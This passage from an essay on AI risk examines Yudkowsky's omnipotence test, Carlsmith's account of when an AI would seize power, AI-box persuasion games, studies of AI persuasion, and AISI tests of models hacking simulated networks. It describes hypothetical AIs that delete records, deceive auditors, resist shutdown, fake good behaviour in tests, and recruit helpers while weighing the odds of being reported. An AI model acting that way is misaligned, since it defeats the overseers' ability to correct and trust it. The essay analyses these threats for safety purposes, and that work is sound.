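Yudkowsky calls such guesses "load-bearing premises" when safety depends on them, and they are easy to overlook. Suppose programmers plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and pause it if they see one. This works only if no gain comes faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would have the AI pause itself whenever it acquires an ability that nobody has approved. For the same reason, he prefers a list of permitted actions to a list of forbidden ones. If thousands of new options suddenly open up, they all stay off limits until somebody adds them to the permitted list.

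The second and third steps are well supported, but the first is too strong, because an AI may hold back for several reasons. It might dislike lying and also expect to get caught. Unlimited power would remove the risk of getting caught, and might also offer a way to succeed without lying. Such an AI would fail the test even though its weakness was not the only thing restraining it.

### Two assistants

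Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to pay its bills and has trained it to keep the number of overdue invoices low. One version of the assistant aims only to keep that number low, and would delete overdue invoices from the records if it could. A second version, with the same job and permissions, wouldn't delete them even if it could. Neither version has permission to delete anything, so the two behave identically for months.

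Now suppose that on one day in 1,000, at random, an administrator's mistake makes deletion possible. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is

1 − 0.999^365 ≈ 0.31

The first assistant therefore has about a 31 per cent chance of destroying records within a year. The second assistant's motives may also be imperfect, but if it would misuse the mistake one time in 100, its chance is about 0.4 per cent. The company should still withhold permission to delete, because that low risk depends partly on the mistake being rare.

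The omnipotence test separates the two assistants without any estimate of how often administrators make mistakes. With unlimited power, the first would delete the invoices and perhaps deceive the auditors as well. The second might pass for either of two reasons, which Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes. A directed AI wants the right outcome, in this case accurate accounts, so it would leave the invoices alone. A limited AI doesn't act in areas that its designers haven't approved, so it would ignore the new delete function until told to use it. Withholding permission from an assistant that wants to delete invoices is opposition, which Yudkowsky accepts only as a backup.

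The test is a thought experiment that nobody can run on a real system. The company could offer both assistants a fake delete button and see which one pressed it. But if the first assistant recognised the trick, it wouldn't press the button and would look as trustworthy as the second.

### Engineering for the worst case

Yudkowsky compares the test to ordinary engineering. If NASA found that a rare alignment of four planets would make its software crash and blow up a rocket, the engineers would conclude that the program had a serious bug, even if no such alignment was due for a century. The alignment matters only because it reveals a general flaw, which might also cause trouble in more ordinary conditions.

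Some flaws appear only in extreme cases. A program that stores years as four digits will fail in the year 10000 but may work perfectly until then. Whether an AI's failure under omnipotence reveals a more general flaw depends on why it fails. If the AI is already looking for ways around its restrictions, that flaw matters at any level of power, whereas a flaw that would appear only if the AI had to redesign a galaxy may not matter in a less powerful system.

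Engineers also normally limit the worst case they design for. They build a bridge to carry far more than the heaviest traffic they expect, but not an infinite weight. The omnipotence test looks unreasonable by comparison because it has no such limit, but a designer could in principle meet it without knowing how powerful the AI would become. The harm in Yudkowsky's scenario comes from the AI's own choices rather than from an outside load, and an AI needs no particular strength to refrain from harm.

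Under Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, which generalises this idea, designers should never build a computation that is trying to hurt them and then try to stop it. Nuclear power stations have concrete containment shells in case the core melts down, but no operator deliberately causes a meltdown on the grounds that the shell will hold. Likewise, developers might disconnect an AI from the internet and put its processors in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, but they should design the AI as if these precautions didn't exist. If the AI ever tried to get out, they should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions had failed.

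*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a forum post, warns that people often conflate several different reasons for reasoning from the worst case. One reason is that an opponent may search for the weakest point in a defence, which makes an unlikely failure much more likely. Another, raised in the comments, is that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one. That is a good reason for a theorist to start with the worst case, but it is not evidence that it will happen.

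### Would people pass?

Most people would probably fail the omnipotence test, but we don't ordinarily conclude that our neighbours are dangerous, because none of them will ever be omnipotent. In *An even deeper atheism*, an essay on how far anyone should trust minds with different values, Carlsmith thinks hardly any human could safely rearrange all the galaxies with nobody able to object. People get along partly because they share some values, and partly because checks and balances mean they never find out what their neighbours would do as dictators.

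A commenter on *Classification of AI alignment research*, another forum post, was more optimistic about people and would feel comfortable making at least some humans "God". The commenter expected the world to be better from moment to moment under such a person than it is now, though humanity might permanently lose control of its future.

The comparison with people shows that something can fail the test and still be safe to live with. But long experience has taught us roughly what one person can do. A person can't make a million copies of herself or become ten times as capable over a weekend, and the people who might restrain her have the same general kind of abilities. Carlsmith himself warns that AI could upset the balance of power people rely on. If it did, the fact that humans had lived safely beside one another would give us little reason to expect to be safe with AI.

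### Limits as ordinary safety measures

Engineers routinely make machines safe by limiting what they can do. A circular saw has a guard, and a lift won't move with its doors open. A saw that was harmless without its guard wouldn't cut wood, so nobody tries to build one. Narayanan and Kapoor take the same approach when they propose giving each AI only the access its task requires.

However, a capable AI with a goal might look for a way around its limits, unlike a saw with a guard. The limits would then hold only if the designers had thought of every way around them that the AI could find. This is a good reason not to rely on external limits alone, but it applies less to a weak AI with few options, and hardly at all to one that isn't trying to get past its limits.

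A commenter on Arbital raised a related doubt about AI systems made of many parts. He asked why a design must stay safe however large the capability gap between its parts, if it is safe as long as no part becomes vastly more capable than the others and the designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap would be dangerous. He didn't expect such gaps to open up unnoticed. Yudkowsky replied that the designers should then have the AI check for such a gap and shut itself down if one appears. Yudkowsky is surely right where this check is easy to add. The commenter has the better case where staying safe under an unlimited gap would mean giving up an otherwise good design, provided his estimate of a safe gap is sound.

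### How good an AI's motives need to be

Carlsmith offers an alternative to the omnipotence test in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), which he wrote shortly before starting a job at Anthropic. He is replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that training gives AI a mix of strange drives and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a worthless future. Carlsmith accepts that current methods can't produce an AI that we would be happy to see pursue its goals without limit. He thinks developers should aim for something less demanding, an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power.

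Whether an AI takes such an opportunity depends, in his account, on how much it wants the power, how content it is with what it can get legitimately, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how strongly it objects to the methods. A simplified version is that the AI makes the attempt if

pG − (1 − p)L > R

Here p is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, G is how much it prefers success to the best legitimate result, L is how bad it considers failure, and R is the strength of its objection to the methods. Suppose G is 10, L is 20 and R is 3. The AI will then rebel only if p is above 23/30, or about 77 per cent. If its developers can keep that estimate below 50 per cent, it will not rebel.

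The same AI fails the omnipotence test. Unlimited power makes p equal to 1, so fear of failure no longer deters the AI. It also makes R smaller, because the AI can choose whichever method it objects to least. Theorists call this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbour". For example, an AI that won't lie finds a way to take over without lying. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI catastrophe assumes something close to this situation, in which takeover is so easy that even a slight wish for power is enough to motivate it. He doesn't think developers should assume this, especially for AI of intermediate ability, which they could use to help make the next generation safe.

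Carlsmith's standard therefore applies to a particular AI in a particular setting. The AI's motives can be quite strange as long as they are good enough for the situations it will actually meet. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI is still safe if the two concepts also agree in the cases that matter. Image classifiers similarly recognise most cats, even though certain doctored pictures that would never confuse a person can fool them. He suspects that small errors do less damage in a rule for rejecting bad actions than in a goal the AI pursues as hard as it can, just as it is easier to recognise an unusual cat than to design the most catlike object possible.

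Carlsmith's standard is stricter than Yudkowsky's in one respect. An AI with perfect values might take over the world and run it very well. It could pass the omnipotence test, which concerns bad outcomes, but Carlsmith would still count it as a failure because people had lost control.

The weak point in Carlsmith's approach is the move from situations where the AI can't rebel to those where it can. One of his readers pointed out that an AI that only wants reward, like the first bill-paying assistant, will work well while it can't escape its controls, and that it shouldn't be surprising if it stops once it can. Carlsmith's answer is to increase an AI's abilities only where it has no chance to rebel, then test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. That would help, but the AI might fake good behaviour in the tests, a danger he takes seriously. He still calls reliance on powerful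 AI with strange motives "extremely scary", and wants developers to move to safer methods as soon as they can.

### A test that nothing passes

Nobody knows how to build a capable AI that passes the omnipotence test, and Arbital calls the wider principle behind the test a "major open problem". Even getting an AI to accept an off switch is difficult. An AI that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee afterwards. If its designers make it value having an off switch, it will still want nobody to press it. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever people want to press it, it will try to stop people from wanting to press it. If they make it want to shut down once somebody presses the switch, it may first build another program to fetch the coffee.

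In *Ethical Injunctions*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky sketched one way an AI might fail safely. If it concluded that it ought to deceive its programmers, it would take this as a sign of malfunction and shut down. The rule has to operate before the AI considers whether shutting down is a good idea, because a malfunctioning AI would probably decide that it wasn't. This is a sensible safeguard, but it still requires the AI to recognise when it is planning to deceive.

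The test is currently useless as a condition for releasing an AI, because no AI would pass it. It is more useful for finding hidden assumptions. A team that asks how its AI would behave with unlimited power may discover that its safety case depends on the AI never getting a certain password. The team can then redesign the AI or, if it doesn't know how, at least guard the password more carefully.

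### Mistaking the test for a forecast

The test imagines an omnipotent AI, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky expects one, so it doesn't support the charge that arguments about AI risk assume omnipotence. He proposes backup measures for an AI with "realistic amounts of power" that can't break the laws of physics, and he allows that no AI may ever be able to use unlimited power well. Critics should judge him on his actual forecasts, which he makes elsewhere. Even people who share his concerns can misread the test. *Classification of AI alignment research* originally defined superintelligent AI partly as AI that "almost passes the omnipotence test". After a reader pointed out that the test concerns an AI's safety and not its power, the writer changed the phrase to "almost omnipotent".

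Even if every AI we know how to build would fail the test, it wouldn't follow that disaster is likely. Failing means that an AI would do terrible things if it had unlimited power. To predict disaster, someone also has to show that a real AI will have enough power to do them, and that its other motives and its fear of failure won't stop it. Yudkowsky bases his own pessimism on a less demanding standard. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some crucial engineering task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects disaster because he thinks present techniques can't achieve even that.

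## Persuasion

Many accounts of how an AI might take power include a stage at which it talks people into helping. How capable it would have to be at that stage depends on which of these claims the account relies on:

- AI can shift the average opinion of a large group.
- AI can persuade better than people who are skilled at persuading.
- AI can win over one particular person it has chosen.
- AI can bring almost anyone to believe or do almost anything through conversation.

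Only the last claim describes superpersuasion. OpenAI's abandoned threshold for persuasion came close to it, but people also use the word for much less. After researchers showed in June 2026 that AI could out-argue expert humans, Clark (2026) put "Superpersuasion" in the headline of his newsletter, *Import AI 462*. The AI in those experiments moved opinions by an average of about 14 points on a 100-point scale, which is impressive but far from control over people's minds.

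### The AI-box games

The best-known support for the strong claim comes from games that Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. People had suggested keeping a dangerous AI "in a box", a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its programmers. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers were the weak point. He claimed that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", where "transhuman" means a mind more capable than any human's. When people told him that nothing an AI said could make them release it, he offered to play the AI.

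Each game took place in a private chat channel and lasted at least two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, could refuse for any reason or none. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or trick the gatekeeper into typing the right words, because the gatekeeper had to let the AI out voluntarily. He promised the first gatekeeper $10 and the second $20 for holding out, and both let him out. *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, against people who had offered stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won one, lost the next two and stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he was losing. The rules forbid the players to reveal what they said.

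Three wins in five games are consistent with a true success rate between about 15 and 95 per cent. Since the conversations are secret, nobody else can check whether the gatekeepers gave in to a good argument or to curiosity. The first two gatekeepers lost very little by giving in, and they released nothing dangerous. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The games count against anyone who is certain that no words could change his mind. But a human won them, so they can't show that a superintelligence would have powers that humans lack. They are better evidence about guards who have sole authority over the decision and have to keep talking. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time.

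Another argument for superpersuasion doesn't depend on the games. Every successful salesman, preacher or cult leader wins over some people, and most of us are probably susceptible to somebody. An AI that could imitate whichever persuader suited each listener might therefore win over nearly everyone. But followers partly choose their leaders. A preacher's congregation is made up of people who came to hear him and stayed, so his success with them doesn't show that he could convert a stranger picked by someone else.

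### How far one conversation moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. They included more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

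The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. Talking to GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to it remained.

An average doesn't show how many people changed their minds. A shift of 11.8 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that a quarter of the participants moved 47 points and the rest didn't move. This difference might not matter to someone who wants to sway an election, but it would matter a great deal if they needed a particular official to agree.

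People's opinions of well-known politicians are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), puts the American effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100, among more than 2,300 people. About a third of the effect remained after a month. The effect is small, but Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

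Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Americans who had talked to a pro-Harris chatbot were 3 percentage points more likely to choose Kamala Harris than those who had talked to a pro-Trump one. The gaps were 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, so the effect of one alone was smaller. In Canada, for example, the chatbot that supported Mark Carney raised his share by about 5 points. The effects were larger on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs, perhaps because few voters had firm views on it.

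### What makes an AI more persuasive

Larger models persuade better, but the gain is modest. In the *Science* experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. At that rate, going from 12 points to 40 would take nearly 18 more tenfold increases, which nobody could achieve.

Training methods made more difference than model size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. A group with little money could therefore have a persuasive AI, and the largest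 companies' safeguards wouldn't apply to it.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI becomes more persuasive by tailoring its arguments to each person, as many people fear. Giving the models information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. If the human's chance of success was 50 per cent, GPT-4's would be 64 per cent. But this comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed.

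Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. It also made them less accurate, probably because a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs short of good ones. In fact-checking, 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under the others. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people, because a model told to make things up did no better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," the social scientist David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

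Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by about 16 points, or 26 points among those who initially disagreed. This is a large effect for one conversation. They also estimated that nearly a third of the AI's claims would be inaccurate. These estimates are based on methods from early 2025 and are not an upper limit on what later AI could do.

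### Competing with skilled people

A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang found that early AI systems were, on average, about as persuasive as people. Later experiments gave the human persuaders stronger incentives to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025; first version Schoenegger et al.) describes an online quiz with 1,242 participants. Some were paid for answering correctly, and others for steering a quiz taker toward an answer that was sometimes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also used as a persuader, with the same task as the human persuaders.

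Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 68 per cent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 60 per cent when it was human. People working alone averaged 70 per cent accuracy. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 62 per cent with a human and 55 per cent with Claude. Claude was clearly better at misleading people, but it changed only about 15 answers in every 100.

Claude's lead over humans also shrank, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by roughly a point with each further question. People who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. DeepSeek v3, the other model Liu and colleagues tested, had no significant overall advantage over people.

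The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary people who could earn a bonus. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested experts as well, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also held a tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public, and hired professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

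| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

Practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place did not significantly improve the debaters' performance. The unrestricted AI answered in under a second with nearly 300 words and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed, about 55 words and a minute and a half per reply, it made about 12 claims and lost its lead, doing exactly as well as the coached debaters.

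This suggests that the AI won because it was faster and knew more, not because it understood people in a way experts don't. Its advantage is still real, since nobody trying to persuade people would slow the AI down. But it is a poor reason to expect superpersuasion, because people can absorb only so many facts in 15 minutes.

The AI converted 48 per cent of the people who began by opposing its position, while the various groups of human persuaders converted 24 to 34 per cent. The debaters had also picked these issues because they expected to argue them well. Someone who needed a particular opponent to agree would have had slightly worse than even odds, even though changing sides had no consequences for that person.

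When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Getting people to act

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. The canvassers and an AI also competed to raise money for Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

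*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two more experiments, in which AI asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on the petition's own website. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in the first experiment and 20 in the second.

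The models and instructions that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures. The two effects were almost uncorrelated in one experiment (0.05) and weakly correlated in the other (0.18), and neither correlation was statistically significant. Supplying facts changed opinions the most but was the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with it, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised.

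Trials that measure only opinions could therefore overstate or understate an AI's ability to recruit helpers. An AI that failed to convert its opponents might still persuade supporters to act. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so success with petitions is weak evidence of whether people would break the law for an AI.

### Ordinary life

All the experiments described so far recruited people to have a conversation. In the voter studies, people also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for four weeks, so that they would get used to it and trust it. For the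 next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used the ordinary chatbot for those weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions vary. One open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that these effects would shift the result of a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The open conversation's effect was similar in size to those in earlier trials. A review by Tappin and colleagues, which Velez and colleagues cite, found that AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories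 by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

The secret version had such a small effect partly because four in ten of its users never saw an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features to bring up economic topics. When they adjusted for this, the estimated effect on people who did see an argument was still only 0.068. Its users were also more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it.

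Velez and colleagues used only instructions and did not train the model to persuade. A company less worried about getting caught could also have pushed harder. Their result still shows that multiplying the effect of one persuasive conversation by the number of chatbot users doesn't give the total effect.

Warnings may weaken the effect further. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand pooled all their experiments and found that short warnings about AI persuasion roughly halved its effect. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

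Other conditions remain untested. The expert trials paired strangers, and nobody has measured how well an AI could persuade someone who had confided in it for five years. The AI systems in these trials didn't threaten people, bribe them or pose as someone they knew, and few ethics committees would allow it. Participants also risked at most a small bonus, whereas a bank employee or a soldier might risk a job or a prison sentence.

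These omissions bias the results in different directions. Paying people to listen makes AI look more persuasive than it would be in ordinary life, and low stakes probably do too. Leaving out money, threats and impersonation makes it look less influential than it could be. But those methods depend less on skill at argument than on having something to offer or threaten with. An employee who obeys a message because he believes it came from his manager hasn't changed his mind, and better identity checks would prevent this however persuasive the AI became.

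### Scale and detection

Suppose an AI needs one person to do something for it, that any of 300 people would do, and that each approach independently succeeds with a probability of 1 per cent. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If many different people could do what an AI wants, it can approach many of them instead of relying on extraordinary skill at persuasion. An AI that fails 99 times in 100 would probably still get what it wanted.

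Now suppose that each approach also has a 2 per cent chance of being reported, and that a report ends the whole effort. Each approach ends in success 1 per cent of the time, in a report 2 per cent of the time, and in neither 97 per cent of the time. The chance that success comes first is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02) = 1/3

The AI would approach about 33 people on average before it succeeded or was reported, so having 300 people to try hardly helps. To get back to a 95 per cent chance of success with the same risk of a report, it would have to persuade 38 per cent of the people it approached, because 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02) is 0.95. A small chance of detection therefore raises the share of people the AI must be able to persuade almost fortyfold.

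Real defences may work better or worse than this. A report helps only if somebody acts on it before the AI finishes its other approaches, and people may be too embarrassed to make one. Requiring two people to approve an action can help even if nobody reports anything. If the AI has an independent 1 per cent chance of persuading each person, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of persuading both members of a pair, and about a 3 per cent chance of persuading both members of at least one of 300 separate pairs. The benefit is smaller if what persuades one member also tends to persuade the other.

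### Which threats need superpersuasion

A threat model depends on superpersuasion, or something close to it, if the AI has to win over particular people who have strong reasons to refuse and it can't try others instead. For example, the AI might have to convince a single determined guard to let it escape, talk a certain president into starting a nuclear war, or persuade most of a population to give up its own government. No experiment has shown such an ability, and the trend with model size gives little reason to expect it soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of a low ceiling on persuading people against their own interests is also untested, so the possibility remains open. But anyone whose argument depends on superpersuasion has to give some reason to believe in it beyond the AI's intelligence.

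Ordinary influence is enough to commit fraud, tip a close election, or find one accomplice among thousands of candidates. It may also be enough for a gradual loss of control, since the AI might not need to persuade anyone to do something they would regret at the time.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum discussion, extends this argument to the takeover of a country. An AI could help several ambitious people win power, which Lenin and Bonaparte managed with only human abilities. One objection is that such leaders never had complete control, because other people could resist them. The examples are also unrepresentative, since most people who try to take over a country fail. Supporting several candidates would improve the AI's chances, but more people could then expose it.

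AI changes these threats most clearly by lowering their cost. The professional canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost at least £23, while an AI can hold one for pence. A small group could afford a campaign that once needed hundreds of paid staff, if it could find enough people willing to talk to an AI about politics. Only about one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

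## Breaking into computer systems

In many accounts of AI catastrophe, the AI breaks into computers to copy itself, steal money or disable its opponents' defences. In some, the AI only has to find software flaws faster than human experts do. In others, it has to compromise a realistic network unaided, and in a few it has to be able to enter any system, including the most carefully guarded military ones.

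In threat models where people use AI for crime, espionage or sabotage, it is enough for the AI to find flaws quickly, because people can do the rest of the work. An AI escaping from its developer would have to carry out a whole intrusion itself, but it could target any poorly defended company with enough computers. To disarm every major power at once, an AI would have to get into every system that could be used against it.

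The arithmetic is very different for these last two plans. Suppose there are 50 well-guarded systems, and an AI has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting into each. Its chance of getting into all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. If its chance against each were only 5 per cent, it would still get into at least one 92 per cent of the time.

### From Mythos to Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and has models attack them. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's newly announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the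 first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all 10.

As with the 100-step plan described earlier, small improvements at each step can make a model finish much more often. If the steps were independent and the model could not retry any of them, it would finish three attempts in ten by getting each step right 96.3 per cent of the time, and six in ten at 98.4 per cent. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six attempts in ten. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site which the April version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10 attempts.

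AISI was already revising its forecasts before this. It tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly 6-fold a year. The newest models then exceeded the trend by so much that The Decoder said it was uncertain whether reliable forecasting was possible.

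Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating the danger, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined this argument. The similar results are good evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't unique, but not that it was weak.

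AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI published the results on December 1.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
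|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in 12 attempts suggest a true success rate of at least 78 per cent under those conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do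 in its ranges before. AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, not attacking it. Some news coverage had contrasted those five months with the five hours. AISI hasn't published a time for human attackers, so the result doesn't show how much faster than people the models were.

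### What the test conditions change

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so its results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. But someone who stole a model's weights might be able to remove its safeguards. Refusals also do little to restrain a misaligned AI that acts without being asked.

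Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team watching the network and responding. The test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once somebody noticed them. Suppose a team has a 5 per cent chance each hour of noticing and removing an intruder. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would escape notice about 45 per cent of the time (0.95^15.4), and one lasting 42.6 hours about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater speed would be a large advantage against such a team, unless the model had to slow down to stay hidden.

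A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore much better evidence that they can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from outside. Real attackers often get a foothold by other means, so the test is still relevant to many attacks. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test starting from inside and from outside separately.

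Other conditions made the task harder or had mixed effects. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). But that floor applies only to Zero Energy and similar networks, not to a company with an alert security team.

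Direct evidence also shows that some systems still keep these models out. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of the model on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none of those rated "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 per cent at each of the three lower levels, so models may soon solve Elite challenges too. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the ratings are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI.

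### Programs with nothing to exploit

Better intruders don't necessarily get into more systems, because some systems could have no flaws to find. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) explains that this has long been the gold standard for correct software but too expensive for almost everyone. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

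In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. While writing them, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that the standard defences are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs.

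The proofs concern 239 small programs that Google's OSS-Fuzz project uses to test the libraries by feeding them large numbers of inputs. For each such program P, Claude proved a statement of this form:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, P(x) exits normally

Exiting normally means finishing without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so ordinary testing could never cover them all. If the proof's assumptions hold, even a superintelligence couldn't find one that crashes the program, just as it couldn't beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe.

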